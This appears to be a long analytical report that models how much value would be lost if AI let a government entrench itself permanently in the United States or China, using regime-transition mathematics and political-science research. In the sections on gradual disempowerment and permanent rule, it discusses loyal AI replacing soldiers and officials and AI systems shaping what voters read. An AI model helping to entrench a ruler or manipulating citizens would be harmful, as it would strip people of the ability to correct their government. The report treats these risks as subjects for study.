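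von Knebel adds competition between countries to the argument. He reviews research on why democracies have survived as well as why they arose, and finds three advantages over dictatorships: faster growth and innovation, success in war, and better use of information. AI could weaken all of them. Research would depend less on a free society if machines did it, and armies would depend less on willing soldiers. The Soviet Union failed partly because its planners could not process enough information, and AI might do that for a future dictatorship.

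Democracies may never have had some of these advantages, in which case AI cannot remove them. Von Knebel reports that studies disagree about whether democracies innovate more, and he acknowledges that the history of democracy is too short to support firm generalisations. Even if AI removed a real advantage, democracies and dictatorships would then be evenly matched, which would not by itself give Americans a reason to abandon democracy. Dictators' subordinates also lie to them, as Chinese officials do when they send false figures to Beijing, and more computing power does not make those subordinates honest. His argument is stronger if autocracies gain a lead, for example because they deploy AI weapons with fewer scruples.

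*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone setting out to take it. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each decision to replace a person with AI may be sensible, and companies that refuse may lose out to competitors. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to shape the law, and AI systems can shape what voters read and want. Elections might continue for decades but have less and less effect on what the government does.

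One reply is that voters would keep their legal powers throughout the change. They could tax the profits of AI companies, reserve some decisions for people, and use their own AI advisers to notice when the government stopped responding to them. This reply seems fairly strong for the next few decades, when voters could still act on what they noticed. It is weaker over longer periods, because a country that limited its use of AI might fall behind its rivals, and voters might gradually give up control to avoid that.

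If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the United States might never become an autocracy, so *p* could stay high, but *d*, the value of a democratic future, would fall because elections would no longer give people much control. The American loss from entrenchment would shrink whether *p* or *d* fell. But none of these three arguments is specific to the United States. If automation halved *p* in both countries, and the two AI regimes were equally bad, the gap between the American and Chinese losses would also halve.

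### From yearly risks to *p*

The range for China came from the yearly chance that Party rule ends. The American calculation has to allow for movement in both directions. Let *b* be the yearly chance that democracy breaks down, *r* the yearly chance that an autocracy returns to democracy, and *s* the chance that the country is a democracy when the period begins. Over *T* years,

*p* = *m* + (*s* − *m*) × [1 − e^(−(*b* + *r*)*T*)] / [(*b* + *r*)*T*], where *m* = *r* / (*b* + *r*)

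Here *m* is the share of time the country would spend as a democracy in the very long run, and e is again the mathematical constant.

One option is to set *s* to 1, since most indices still class the United States as a democracy. A more cautious option is 0.65, the average probability that experts in Bright Line Watch's July survey gave to free and fair elections in 2032. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy since 1946 lasted 28 years, which implies a yearly chance of ending of about 2.5%, so one option for *r* is 2.5%. A lower value of 0.5% allows for AI that makes an ordinary autocracy much harder to remove without making it permanent. The table gives *p* for the next hundred years.

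| Yearly chance of breakdown | *s* = 1, *r* = 2.5% | *s* = 1, *r* = 0.5% | *s* = 0.65, *r* = 2.5% | *s* = 0.65, *r* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (limit from rich democracies) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.7% (countries rated Free in 2005) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2% (a pessimistic guess) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The top left figure is calculated as if the United States were a healthy rich democracy, which it no longer clearly is. The bottom right figure uses the most pessimistic value for every input. Experts gave their 65% estimate before the midterms, and they tend to be too pessimistic, so the right value of *s* is probably higher. Values of *p* from about 0.5 to 0.9 seem defensible, with the most likely value between 0.7 and 0.75, so the 0.7 in the worked example was reasonable.

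As with China, one reason to choose a value lower in the range is that a country where entrenchment succeeded probably had weak institutions to begin with.

With the original illustrative values, the range gives an American loss of 50 to 74, compared with 26 to 44 for China. Assuming the two AI regimes are equally bad, the American loss would fall within China's range only if the American *p* were 0.4 or lower. That would require both a high risk of breakdown and a poor chance of recovery.

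A lower *p* makes the loss smaller without making permanent AI autocracy any better. If *p* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the loss falls from 74 to 50, but life under the regime is still worth 20, with the same prisons and no way out. The loss is smaller because the baseline is 24 points lower, since the country would have spent 40 more years of the century under ordinary autocracy. Preventing those extra years of autocracy would be worth 24 points, but only if the country also avoided entrenchment.

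## Does today's form of government still matter over centuries?

The ranges for *p* cover the next hundred years, but a permanent regime could last for thousands. Few countries keep one form of government for even a century. In the last hundred years Hungary has been a monarchy, a communist dictatorship, a democracy and, by V-Dem's classification, an autocracy again. If China and the United States would otherwise each change regime many times over the next thousand years, it may hardly matter which of them is a democracy today, and permanent autocracy would destroy almost as much value in China as in the United States.

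### A model with two regimes

Suppose an autocracy has a yearly chance λ of becoming a democracy, and a democracy has a yearly chance μ of becoming an autocracy. (The American calculation called these rates *r* and *b*.) In the long run, a country spends a share λ/(λ + μ) of its time as a democracy, whichever form of government it starts with. With λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.01, that share is two-thirds.

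The chance of being a democracy is initially 100% for a country that starts as one and 0% for a country that starts as an autocracy. After *t* years, the gap between their chances has shrunk to e^(−(λ + μ)*t*). It halves about every 23 years and is down to 5% after a century. Added up over all future years, the gap is 1/(λ + μ), or about 33 years. This is how many more years, on average, the country that starts as a democracy spends as one.

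Over 1,000 years, the country that starts democratic would spend about 678 years as a democracy on average, and the country that starts autocratic about 644. The table gives the losses from entrenchment with the original illustrative values.

| Horizon | *p*, democratic start | *p*, autocratic start | Loss, democratic start | Loss, autocratic start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.77 | 0.46 | 66 | 47 |
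| 300 years | 0.70 | 0.59 | 62 | 56 |
| 1,000 years | 0.68 | 0.64 | 61 | 59 |

Over a longer horizon, the 33 extra years become a small part of a much larger loss, though for people alive today they could be most of what matters.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies the same reasoning to whether anyone can predictably improve the distant future. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there, such as giving one country a more democratic government. The benefit lasts only until the first "exogenous nullifying event", which is either a disaster that would have ruined the better state anyway or an improvement that would have brought it about anyway. In the two-regime model, these events are democratic transitions (rate λ) and breakdowns (rate μ), with a combined rate of λ + μ. A durable American democracy cannot preserve its head start on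 its own, because even if it could never fail, a China with λ = 0.02 would catch up after 50 years on average.

Historical rates suggest a longer head start. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used records of 193 countries from 1800 to 2018 to estimate the yearly chances of moving between the 21 levels of the Polity index. By those estimates, a full democracy takes an average of 337 years to become an autocracy, and a full autocracy takes an average of 84 years to become a democracy. These figures, converted into yearly rates for the two-regime model, give a head start of 67 years and losses of 69 and 65 over 1,000 years. Klimm warns that democracy mostly spread during this period, so the data probably overstate how readily countries move towards it.

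Nobody knows what the rates will be over the next thousand years, which lengthens the expected head start. Suppose there is a 90% chance that λ + μ is 0.03 and a 10% chance that regimes will change a hundred times more slowly. The expected head start over 1,000 years then rises from 33 years to about 116, most of which comes from the 10% chance of slower change, and the gap between the losses grows from 2 to 7.

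### When the two countries have different rates

The losses converge only if both countries have the same rates. Klimm also fitted the model separately to each country with at least 150 years of records. In these fits, China would be mainly autocratic in the long run and the United States mainly democratic. The estimates are rough because a single country's history contains few regime changes, but they point in the same direction as the evidence in the previous two sections.

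With rates based on that evidence, the two countries' losses still differ over long horizons. For China, let λ be 0.007, about two-thirds of the 1.1% yearly chance that Party rule ends, and let μ be 0.01. For the United States, let λ be 0.025 and μ be 0.007. Over 1,000 years, *p* is then 0.79 for the United States and 0.39 for China, and the losses are 67 and 43. The gap of 24 is as large as in the original example, and an unlimited horizon would narrow it only to 22.

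Little of this gap comes from the countries' current forms of government. If China became a democracy tomorrow but kept the same rates of moving into and out of democracy, its estimated loss would rise only from 43 to 47. The other 20 points come from the assumption that China will always be slower than the United States to become a democracy and quicker to stop being one.

That assumption is doubtful, because the low λ may be a property of the Party rather than of China. The 1.1% rate comes from revolutionary regimes, and the next Chinese autocracy might not be revolutionary. Suppose the Party has a 1.1% chance of falling each year, two-thirds of such falls lead to democracy, and China afterwards has the ordinary rates of 0.02 and 0.01. China would then be democratic for an expected 606 of 1,000 years. Its loss would be 56, compared with 61 for a country that is a democracy today and has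 the ordinary rates.

If the cause is much older than the Party, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of institutions would suggest, the gap of 24 could last. Taiwan is some evidence against this, since it shares much of China's older history and has become a lasting democracy. Most of China's disadvantage seems more likely to end with the Party, although that could take a century or more.

### Whether regimes settle with age

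The model also assumes that a regime's chance of ending is the same every year. Old regimes do end less often than young ones, but possibly only because the more fragile regimes have already fallen. If half of all regimes have a 5% yearly chance of falling and the other half 0.5%, the average risk starts at 2.75%. After fifty years, most of the fragile regimes have gone and the average risk among the survivors is about 0.9%, even though no regime has become any safer. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) warns that models that mix at-risk countries with immune ones will overestimate how much risk declines over time.

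In *Authoritarian reversals and democratic consolidation*, the political scientist Milan Svolik similarly distinguishes democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive because of favourable circumstances. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) looks for the age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. It finds that the risks of a military coup and of a takeover by an elected leader change differently over time. The main danger in the United States is a takeover by an elected leader, so evidence that old democracies avoid coups would be little reason to think American democracy is safe.

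Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge to constant rates in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*. They used V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021 to measure how long countries kept roughly the same political institutions. Most of these spells were short, but a few were so long that the average does not settle on any value. They also found that, contrary to the two-regime model's prediction, individual countries do not converge on the average for all countries.

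For spells like these, the chance of a change in the coming year is roughly one divided by the spell's age in years. If whole regimes followed the same rule, the Party, after 77 years, would have an even chance of lasting another 77 and about a 7% chance of lasting another thousand. With a constant risk of 1.1% a year, lasting another thousand would be practically impossible. If the rule also applied to American democracy, dated from 1965, and both countries had the ordinary rates after their first change of regime, the gap between their losses over 1,000 years would be about 10. The gap is about 4 when the Party has the constant 1.1% risk and the United States has the ordinary rates from the start.

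The data only weakly support applying the rule to whole regimes. A spell in these data ends when institutions change noticeably, but China's institutions changed a great deal after Mao while the Party stayed in power. The records also cover only 122 years, so they cannot show how often regimes last a thousand years.

Klimm, by contrast, tested whether a country's earlier scores improved the predictions and found that a model with no memory fitted best. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Klimm's test went back seven years at most and could easily miss an effect that builds up over decades. The test also penalised extra parameters, and with 21 possible scores, including one more year raises their number from 420 to 8,820.

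Countries also tend to change regime together, as many did in the 1930s and after the Soviet collapse, but Klimm's model treats their changes as independent. If each country's own chances of changing regime stay the same, this correlation doesn't affect the expected loss in either country.

Changes in the rates from one era to the next are a bigger problem. Uhlig and colleagues find that from 1900 to 1930, many monarchies and colonies that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic were very stable. By the middle of the century, such governments were no longer stable, while extreme autocracies had become so. Only democracies were stable throughout. A projection based on the rates in 1920 would have been badly wrong within a few decades, and AI could change the rates again, perhaps to almost zero.

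### If regimes stop changing

MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that past upheaval is poor evidence that upheaval will continue, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He thinks the coming century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be.

To include this possibility, let κ be the yearly chance that a country's current regime becomes permanent. Loyal AI could make an autocracy permanent, and AI that enforces a liberal constitution could do the same for a democracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and as a result the values of its Founding Fathers last for an extremely long time.

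Let *x* be the chance of ending as a permanent democracy from a democratic start, and *y* the chance from an autocratic start. A democracy either becomes permanent or breaks down first, and an autocracy either becomes permanent or democratises first, so:

- *x* = (κ + μ*y*) / (κ + μ)
- *y* = λ*x* / (κ + λ)

Solving these gives *x* = (κ + λ) / (κ + λ + μ) and *y* = λ / (κ + λ + μ). With λ = 0.02, μ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the chances are *x* = 87.5% and *y* = 25%. Nothing changes after that, so the advantage of starting as a democracy is permanent.

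This baseline includes a chance that the country avoids entrenchment now but becomes a permanent autocracy later. If the later regime is also worth *e*, the loss from entrenchment now is the chance of permanent democracy multiplied by *d* − *e*, which is 80 in the example. The table leaves out the years before a regime becomes permanent, which would be a tiny part of a very long future.

| κ | Average wait for permanence | *x*, democratic start | *y*, autocratic start | Loss, democratic start | Loss, autocratic start |
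|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 68% | 65% | 54 | 52 |
| 1% | 100 years | 75% | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3% | 33 years | 83% | 33% | 67 | 27 |
| 5% | 20 years | 87.5% | 25% | 70 | 20 |

The difference between the two chances is κ / (κ + λ + μ), which is the chance that a regime becomes permanent before an event erases the initial difference. When κ is far below λ + μ, today's regimes hardly matter. When κ equals λ + μ, as in the 3% row, half of the initial difference is permanent.

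In the bottom row China loses 20, as it did on the frozen baseline, but here the loss is small because China has a 75% chance of becoming a permanent autocracy later even if it escapes now. A high risk of permanent autocracy also lowers the estimated loss on the prior-expectation baseline.

Later entrenchments should be counted when deciding whether to stop one attempt, because stopping it leaves the country exposed to the next, but not when estimating the total loss from permanent autocracy. If only democracies could become permanent, every country would eventually become a permanent democracy. In that case, with κ at 5% for democracies, the losses over 1,000 years would be 79 from a democratic start and 76 from an autocratic one. The large gap in the table therefore depends on autocracies being able to make themselves permanent.

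Autocracies may well become permanent more easily than democracies, since a democracy's voters and legislatures would have to agree to bind their successors, while a dictator would not need their agreement. With κ at 5% for autocracies but 1% for democracies, the chances of permanent democracy fall to 58% and 17%, and the losses to 47 and 13. If democracies could never become permanent, both countries would eventually become permanent autocracies, and preventing one entrenchment would only delay this.

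### How anyone could tell

Counting regime changes is the obvious way to find out whether κ is rising, but it is slow. If there were 90 autocracies and λ were 0.02, about 18 would become democracies in a decade. If half of the autocracies had become permanent at the start, about 9 would. If none had, the chance of seeing 9 or fewer would be only about 1.5%, so a decade of counting would give good grounds to suspect that some had become permanent. The grounds would be weaker if regime changes came in waves, because decades with few changes would then be more common than this calculation implies. But if κ were 5%, about 39% of all regimes would already be permanent by the end of that decade.

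Earlier warning would have to come from what used to bring regimes down, such as disloyalty among soldiers and officials. If developers could show that an AI system kept the same loyalties through years of updates and attacks, that would be important evidence. If those loyalties often drifted, or outsiders could alter them, κ would probably be low.

Conquest is another, and the cost of defending against new weapons should give some indication of whether it will remain a threat.

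The most informative test would be a succession crisis, a lost war or an economic collapse in an autocracy that had replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI. If several such regimes survived shocks that had usually brought down similar governments, that would be strong evidence of a high κ, and the fall of a single one would be fairly good evidence against it. No autocracy has yet replaced that many people with AI, so the long survival of today's regimes is only weak evidence about κ.

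## How much worse would permanent AI rule be than ordinary autocracy?

The estimates of *p* concern how often regimes change, so they cannot be used to check whether 100, 40 and 20 are sensible values for democracy, ordinary autocracy and permanent AI autocracy. The 20 is the most open to doubt. The Chinese Communist Party already censors the press, jails its opponents and watches the streets with cameras, so a China that it ruled forever might look much like China today. On this "more of the same" view, *e* is close to *a*, and China loses only the chance of becoming a democracy.

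### What permanence takes away

China's history is a good reason to doubt this view. *Poverty in China since 1950* (Ravallion, 2021) describes how Mao's Great Leap Forward moved labour from farming into industry between 1958 and 1962 and led to a famine that killed some 30 to 40 million people. Its failure strengthened the Party's economic reformers, including Deng Xiaoping, and Mao's resistance to them led to the Cultural Revolution. Deng's reforms began in 1978, two years after Mao died. An AI copy of Mao, like the copies of Stalin that MacAskill imagines, might have blocked these reforms indefinitely.

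Unrest and dependence on officials also limit rulers. Protests helped end China's zero-covid lockdowns in 2022, and officials who dislike an order can carry it out slowly or badly. Permanent AI rule would weaken all of these limits at once.

It is less obvious that this makes government worse on average. Suppose an ordinary autocracy is worth 50 in years of tolerable policy and 20 in years of disastrous policy, and has tolerable policy two-thirds of the time. Its average value is 40, the figure used for *a*. If AI froze everything, including policy, at a random moment, the country would have a two-thirds chance of 50 forever and a one-third chance of 20 forever. The expected value would still be 40, although the future would be riskier.

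But a permanent ruler can still make new mistakes. If nothing could correct them, the country would eventually end up permanently under disastrous policy, and *e* would be about 20. If AI only halved the rate of correction, the country would spend half its time under disastrous policy, and *e* would be 35.

Rulers sometimes correct their own mistakes. Mao was still in power when the Great Leap Forward ended, and Xi lifted the COVID lockdowns. AI might also help rulers do this. The Great Leap Forward relied on false reports that collective farms had raised output, and a ruler with honest AI advisers might have learned the truth in time, though he would still have had to care about it.

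### Would a secure ruler be milder?

Rulers use much of their repression to avoid being overthrown, so those with nothing to fear might need less of it, as 80,000 Hours suggested. If everyone knew that revolt was impossible, a government could tolerate protests. If small drones could also stop anyone who turned violent, the police would not need to arrest people for what they might do later. A state that forbade only violent rebellion would still be unfree, but its citizens could say much more than Chinese citizens can now.

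Being safe from overthrow would not remove spite or fanatical ideology as motives for repression, as 80,000 Hours points out. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they were firmly entrenched. Even if a permanent regime allowed people to criticise it, that freedom would be worth less if criticism could not change anything.

80,000 Hours also argues that security corrupts rulers, because those who cannot lose power have no incentive to keep serving other people's interests. A ruler who depends on his people has reasons to frighten them, but also to keep them healthy and productive. Permanent AI rule would remove both reasons, so people's lives would depend mostly on what the ruler happened to want.

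80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make most people materially better off than the richest are today, if rulers allowed it. Forethought considers the argument that they might, because people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so someone with almost unlimited wealth and even a weak wish to do good would spend most of it on doing good. But it objects that some selfish desires, such as wanting to own as much as possible, have no natural limit, and that a ruler with mistaken moral ideas might spend the money on something like endless temples to his favourite god. The argument is more convincing about ordinary living standards, because feeding and housing everyone would cost such a ruler very little, so poverty seems a smaller danger than persecution.

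Research on mass killing partly supports both sides. *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) estimated that governments and other groups killed nearly 170 million people in massacres, genocides and the like between 1900 and 1987. It found that the killing was best explained by how totalitarian a regime was, followed by the regime's involvement in war or rebellion. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* found instead that civil war was the most consistent predictor of when such killing began, and that political openings predicted its onset better than the concentration of power did. If regimes kill mainly when someone contests their hold on power, permanent AI rule would remove the main occasion for killing.

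The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. Tago and a co-author showed that predictions of mass political killing can change significantly depending on which of the two main datasets is used. A more serious problem is that no regime in either dataset was permanent. Even Stalin and Mao had rivals to fear, so the record cannot show how a ruler with nothing to fear would behave.

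### A ruler who has just seized power

The argument from security fits China better than the United States, at least at first. An American ruler who had just ended elections would face hostile governors, army officers who had sworn to defend the Constitution, and millions of people who remembered voting. He would have strong reasons to repress them until his control was complete.

A bad first decade hardly affects the average over a long enough period. If each of the first ten years were worth −50 and each of the next 990 were worth 20, the average over the thousand years would be 19.3. Over a single century, the same ten years would lower the average to 13, which is a serious difference for people alive at the time.

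The kind of person who ends up in charge could have a permanent effect. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power have other bad traits, and that some might want to cause harm. The claim seems to apply more strongly to the United States, where a ruler would have to break the law to entrench himself, than to China, where he would only have to stay in power. If this effect lowered the American *e* from 20 to 10, the American loss on the expected path would rise from 62 to 72.

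But the selection of Chinese leaders also rewards people who can outmanoeuvre their rivals. 80,000 Hours considers that someone might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless race to build AI, though it does not find this very compelling. The claim about bad traits is plausible, but it rests on intuition about who attempts coups, which is too weak to justify changing *e* by much.

### What democracy is worth

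The other disputed quantity is *d* − *a*, the advantage of democracy over ordinary autocracy. Economists have studied democracy's effect on income most closely. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that a country that democratises has about 20% higher income per person 25 years later than it would have had otherwise. Countries tend to democratise just after an economic dip, which distorts simple before-and-after comparisons, so the study adjusted for earlier changes in income. Two other methods gave similar results.

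Eberhardt's *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* allowed democracy's economic effect to differ between countries and found an average of only 10%. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni reviewed 188 studies in *Does Democracy Cause Growth?* and also found a positive effect, so the dispute is now more about the effect's size than its direction.

Some autocracies may not grow more slowly than democracies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separated personalist autocracies from those with working institutions, such as a ruling party that can restrain its leader. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes income 64% higher after fifty years. When they controlled for other differences, they still found slower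 growth only in personalist regimes, but the effect was statistically clear for just two of their six measures of personal rule.

Democracy also seems to help people live longer. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democracies with weighted averages of similar countries that stayed autocratic. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies. For someone with 55 years left to live, that is less than two extra years. In a separate analysis, the link between democracy and deaths from injuries and non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, disappeared when the measure of democracy left out free and fair elections. This suggests that much of the link depends on the power to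 remove a government.

The evidence on children is less consistent. Hoops, Cohen and colleagues (*Democracy Matters for Child Health*, 2025) studied 173 countries and found that a one-point rise in a country's rights score, on a 100-point scale, was associated with two fewer deaths per 1,000 births among girls under five. The estimate cannot apply to rich countries, because a 13-point rise would eliminate even the 2021 average of 25 deaths per 1,000. Bollyky and colleagues cite at least four studies that found no clear relationship between democracy and child mortality, and *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* notes that deaths were higher than expected after democratisation in Grenada and Suriname.

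Mass killing is rarer in rich democracies, but democracy alone doesn't reliably prevent it. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) examines 163 episodes from 1820 to 1998 and finds that they were most common at intermediate levels of democracy and least common at the highest. Among the richest quarter of its observations, each covering one country for one decade, mass killing occurred in 11% of those with the least democracy and 4% of those with the most. This is the most relevant comparison for China and the United States, but it rests on only about four observations with mass killing in the first group and six in the second. In the nineteenth century, more democratic countries were more likely to commit massacres, many of them in colonies, and the United States killed indigenous people while it was a democracy. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity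 and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) finds that democracies overall commit fewer atrocities than autocracies, but that Christian liberal democracies do not.

These effects are too small to justify a gap of 60 points between *d* and *a*. If only income mattered and value were proportional to it, a 20% advantage would put *a* at about 83. If *e* stayed 20 points below *a*, the losses would be about 32 for the United States and 25 for China.

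Freedom has to account for most of the remaining gap. People who want the United States rather than China to lead in AI often cite the one-child policy and the pandemic lockdowns, which show how far the Chinese state will intrude on private life. Someone who values political freedom in itself can reasonably set *a* at 40, but someone who cares only about welfare should probably set it much higher, because daily life for most people in Shanghai is not a catastrophe.

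### China's record on poverty

Some people think autocracy is about as good as democracy or even better, and China's economy is their best evidence. By the World Bank's measure, the share of people in China living in extreme poverty fell from almost 90% in 1981 to under 4% in 2016, a drop of 800 million people. *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* attributes almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction since 1981 to China. India, a democracy, was richer than China in the 1970s but still has widespread child malnutrition.

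Ravallion accepts that China's reduction of poverty after Mao was a huge accomplishment but asks how much of it undid earlier damage. He compares China under Mao with South Korea and Taiwan, which had similar cultures and were also very poor in 1950, but kept family farms and relied more on markets. By his estimate, about two-thirds of China's poverty in 1980 resulted from Mao's policies. The reformed economy took 10 to 20 years to make up the lost ground.

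This weakens the case for Chinese autocracy but does little to support democracy, because South Korea and Taiwan were also under authoritarian rule for most of those thirty years. Ravallion chose them partly because electoral democracy was not a realistic option for China in 1949. The comparison mainly shows how much autocracies differ. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* finds the same pattern in data going back to 1789, with growth varying more among autocracies than among democracies. The Party presided over both a famine and an extraordinary reduction in poverty. Permanent rule could preserve either kind of government, so a good record since 1978 is only modest evidence for a high *e*.

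If ordinary autocracy were better than democracy, the ranking of the two countries would reverse. With *a* at 110 and everything else unchanged, the United States would lose 83 and China 87, because China would have spent more of its future under the better system. Someone who admires the Party's ordinary rule therefore has reason to think China has more to lose, unless they expect the Party's permanent rule to be just as good.

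### Moral progress and the distant future

Over a very long future, growth and health may matter less than whether people continue to improve their moral views. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When many people hold power, some are likely to question accepted ideas, and their disagreement prompts others to reconsider their views. A permanent ruler could treat his subjects kindly and still prevent most of the good that later generations would have discovered. An ordinary autocrat does less such damage because his successors can reverse his policies, so the argument lowers *e* much more than *a*.

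Much of the recent progress in the treatment of women, minorities and animals began in Western countries, but that does not necessarily mean the American *e* is higher. Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage and became a liberal society after it changed its institutions. If free institutions produce moral progress, America's advantage comes from its democracy, which an American dictator would destroy.

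Forethought examines a more extreme view, which it calls Dichotomy, that the future is almost certain to be either extremely good or nearly worthless. If that were true, *d*, *a* and *e* would mostly measure the chance of reaching a near-best future, and how comfortable life was along the way would barely matter. Forethought rejects three arguments for Dichotomy, and each has a different implication for permanent rule.

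One argument is that any reasonably decent society will eventually work out what is best and do it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. If free societies tended to reach the best future, a society under a permanent dictator would be the most likely exception, and the loss from entrenchment would be enormous in both countries.

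Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so many pleasant futures come close to the best. A prosperous permanent autocracy might then be nearly as good as a democracy. Forethought objects that badness seems to have no similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, *e* could fall far below zero under a cruel ruler.

The last argument is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any others, so a future without them is worth almost nothing. Forethought is agnostic about this claim but doubts that it would support Dichotomy, because different groups might divide up the resources. If a free society devoted 10% of its resources to the best uses, it would get about 10% of the possible value.

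A dictator chosen at random from that society would have a 10% chance of devoting everything to the best uses, which gives the same expected value, so pluralism does not automatically produce a better future on average. Any one of three plausible conditions would be enough for it to do so. The first is that people who seize power have worse values than most, and the second is that people in a free society persuade one another over time. The third is that value has an upper limit, because the first 10% of the resources might then achieve most of what is possible, provided the other groups do no great harm with the rest.

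### If democracy would miss most of the value too

If MacAskill is right about how little of the best feasible future humanity will achieve, democracies will miss most of it too. If the best future is worth 1,000 and democracy is worth 100, democracy falls 900 short and permanent AI autocracy falls 980 short. Improving democracy could therefore matter more than protecting it as it is. If the value of democracy, *d*, rose from 100 to 200, the expected American future would gain 70, more than the 62 it would lose to entrenchment at the current *d*. The loss from entrenchment would also rise, to 132 for the United States and 68 for China.

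Assigning democracy a low value makes a dictator look like a better gamble. Suppose a permanent ruler has some chance of creating the best feasible future, and that *e* is otherwise 20. A chance of about 6.3% would cancel the American loss, and about 3.9% would cancel the Chinese one.

This is a weak argument for welcoming a dictator, because an equal chance of a terrible future worth −1,000 would slightly more than cancel the benefit. A free society also has some chance of reaching the best future, which would raise *d*. But the calculation shows that the estimated loss can depend heavily on small chances of extreme outcomes, about which there is almost no evidence.

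### Would the Chinese or the American regime be worse?

The best-supported difference is between rule by one person and rule by an organisation, but China and the United States do not fall neatly on opposite sides of it. Blattman and colleagues name Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as leaders who have systematically removed institutional checks. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* uses the same research to warn about the United States. If the Party entrenched itself as an organisation that could replace its leaders, while an American president entrenched only himself, past growth rates would suggest a higher *e* for China than for the United States. China would lose that advantage if Xi entrenched himself personally.

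Even this evidence may not apply to AI rule. Blattman and colleagues link the penalty to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A state with its own AI workforce might not need private investors, although a single ruler could still start a disastrous war.

China is also far more repressive than the United States today, as every major index shows. That is good evidence for a lower *a* in China, but only weak evidence for a lower *e*. A Chinese regime would inherit existing censors and neighbourhood committees, while an American one would have to build a system of control, but AI would make that much cheaper. Claims that one country's ruler would be crueller or more open to moral argument have even less evidence behind them, because they depend on who that ruler turned out to be.

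Giving both regimes the same value of *e* is therefore a sensible default, but it remains an assumption. If each *e* could lie anywhere from 10 to 30, the American loss could exceed the Chinese loss by anywhere from 4 to 44. The gap varies by a similar amount, from 6 to 48, across the ranges of *p* estimated for the two countries.

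## Should the loss be counted for one country or for the whole world?

So far, this report has estimated the loss to each country separately, against a different baseline for each. Many people who fear permanent AI autocracy care more about its effect on the whole world. The global baseline is the same whether the autocracy arises in the United States or China, so any difference between the two losses must come from something other than the baseline.

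### Two events in one world

Let *W* be the value of the world's future if neither government entrenches itself, *W*(US) its value after American entrenchment, and *W*(China) its value after Chinese entrenchment. The American loss minus the Chinese loss is then:

[*W* − *W*(US)] − [*W* − *W*(China)] = *W*(China) − *W*(US)

The baseline, *W*, cancels when the two losses are compared, so an optimist and a pessimist about the world's future can agree on which event would be worse, provided they agree about the two worlds that would result. Absolute and proportional losses also now rank the events in the same order, because the proportional losses are both calculated by dividing by the same baseline.

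Forecasts still matter, because entrenchment in one country leaves the other country's future open. Suppose the world consisted only of these two countries, with equal weight and the values from the worked example. Chinese entrenchment would leave a permanent autocracy worth 20 and an American future worth 82, for a total of 102. American entrenchment would leave a permanent autocracy worth 20 and a Chinese future worth 58, for a total of 78. The difference is 24, the same as between the national losses of 62 and 38. If each country would otherwise keep its present form of government forever, the totals are 120 and 60, and the difference of 60 again matches the difference between the national losses.

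Better prospects of democracy in China narrow the gap between the two countries' estimated losses, as before. When each country is considered alone, the gap narrows because China has more to lose, but for the world as a whole, it narrows because more would remain if the United States became a permanent autocracy.

The remaining country might also entrench itself later. With the chances used earlier, 10% for the United States and 50% for China, the future in which the United States remains is worth 75.8 and the one in which China remains is worth 39, so the gap grows to 36.8. Discounting for expected entrenchment makes sense here, because a world that has lost American democracy is worse off if China is likely to become a permanent autocracy too. The same discount was misleading as a guide to which country needed protecting.

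These sums assume that neither event has any effect abroad, which is unrealistic for two great powers.

### Which country should lead in AI

People who ask whether the United States or China should lead in AI are comparing two futures for the whole world, so China's existing authoritarianism does not make a Chinese victory more acceptable. On the frozen baseline, China's citizens would lose only 20 if the Party's rule became permanent. But if the winner's form of government spread everywhere and lasted forever, the world would be worth 100 under American democracy and 20 under the Party.

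Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranked the likely abusers of AI in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He put China's government first because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance system, as Desmarais reports in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says*. Democracies that are competitive in AI came next, followed by other autocracies with large data centres, and then AI companies. Amodei thinks Chinese people are the most likely to suffer.

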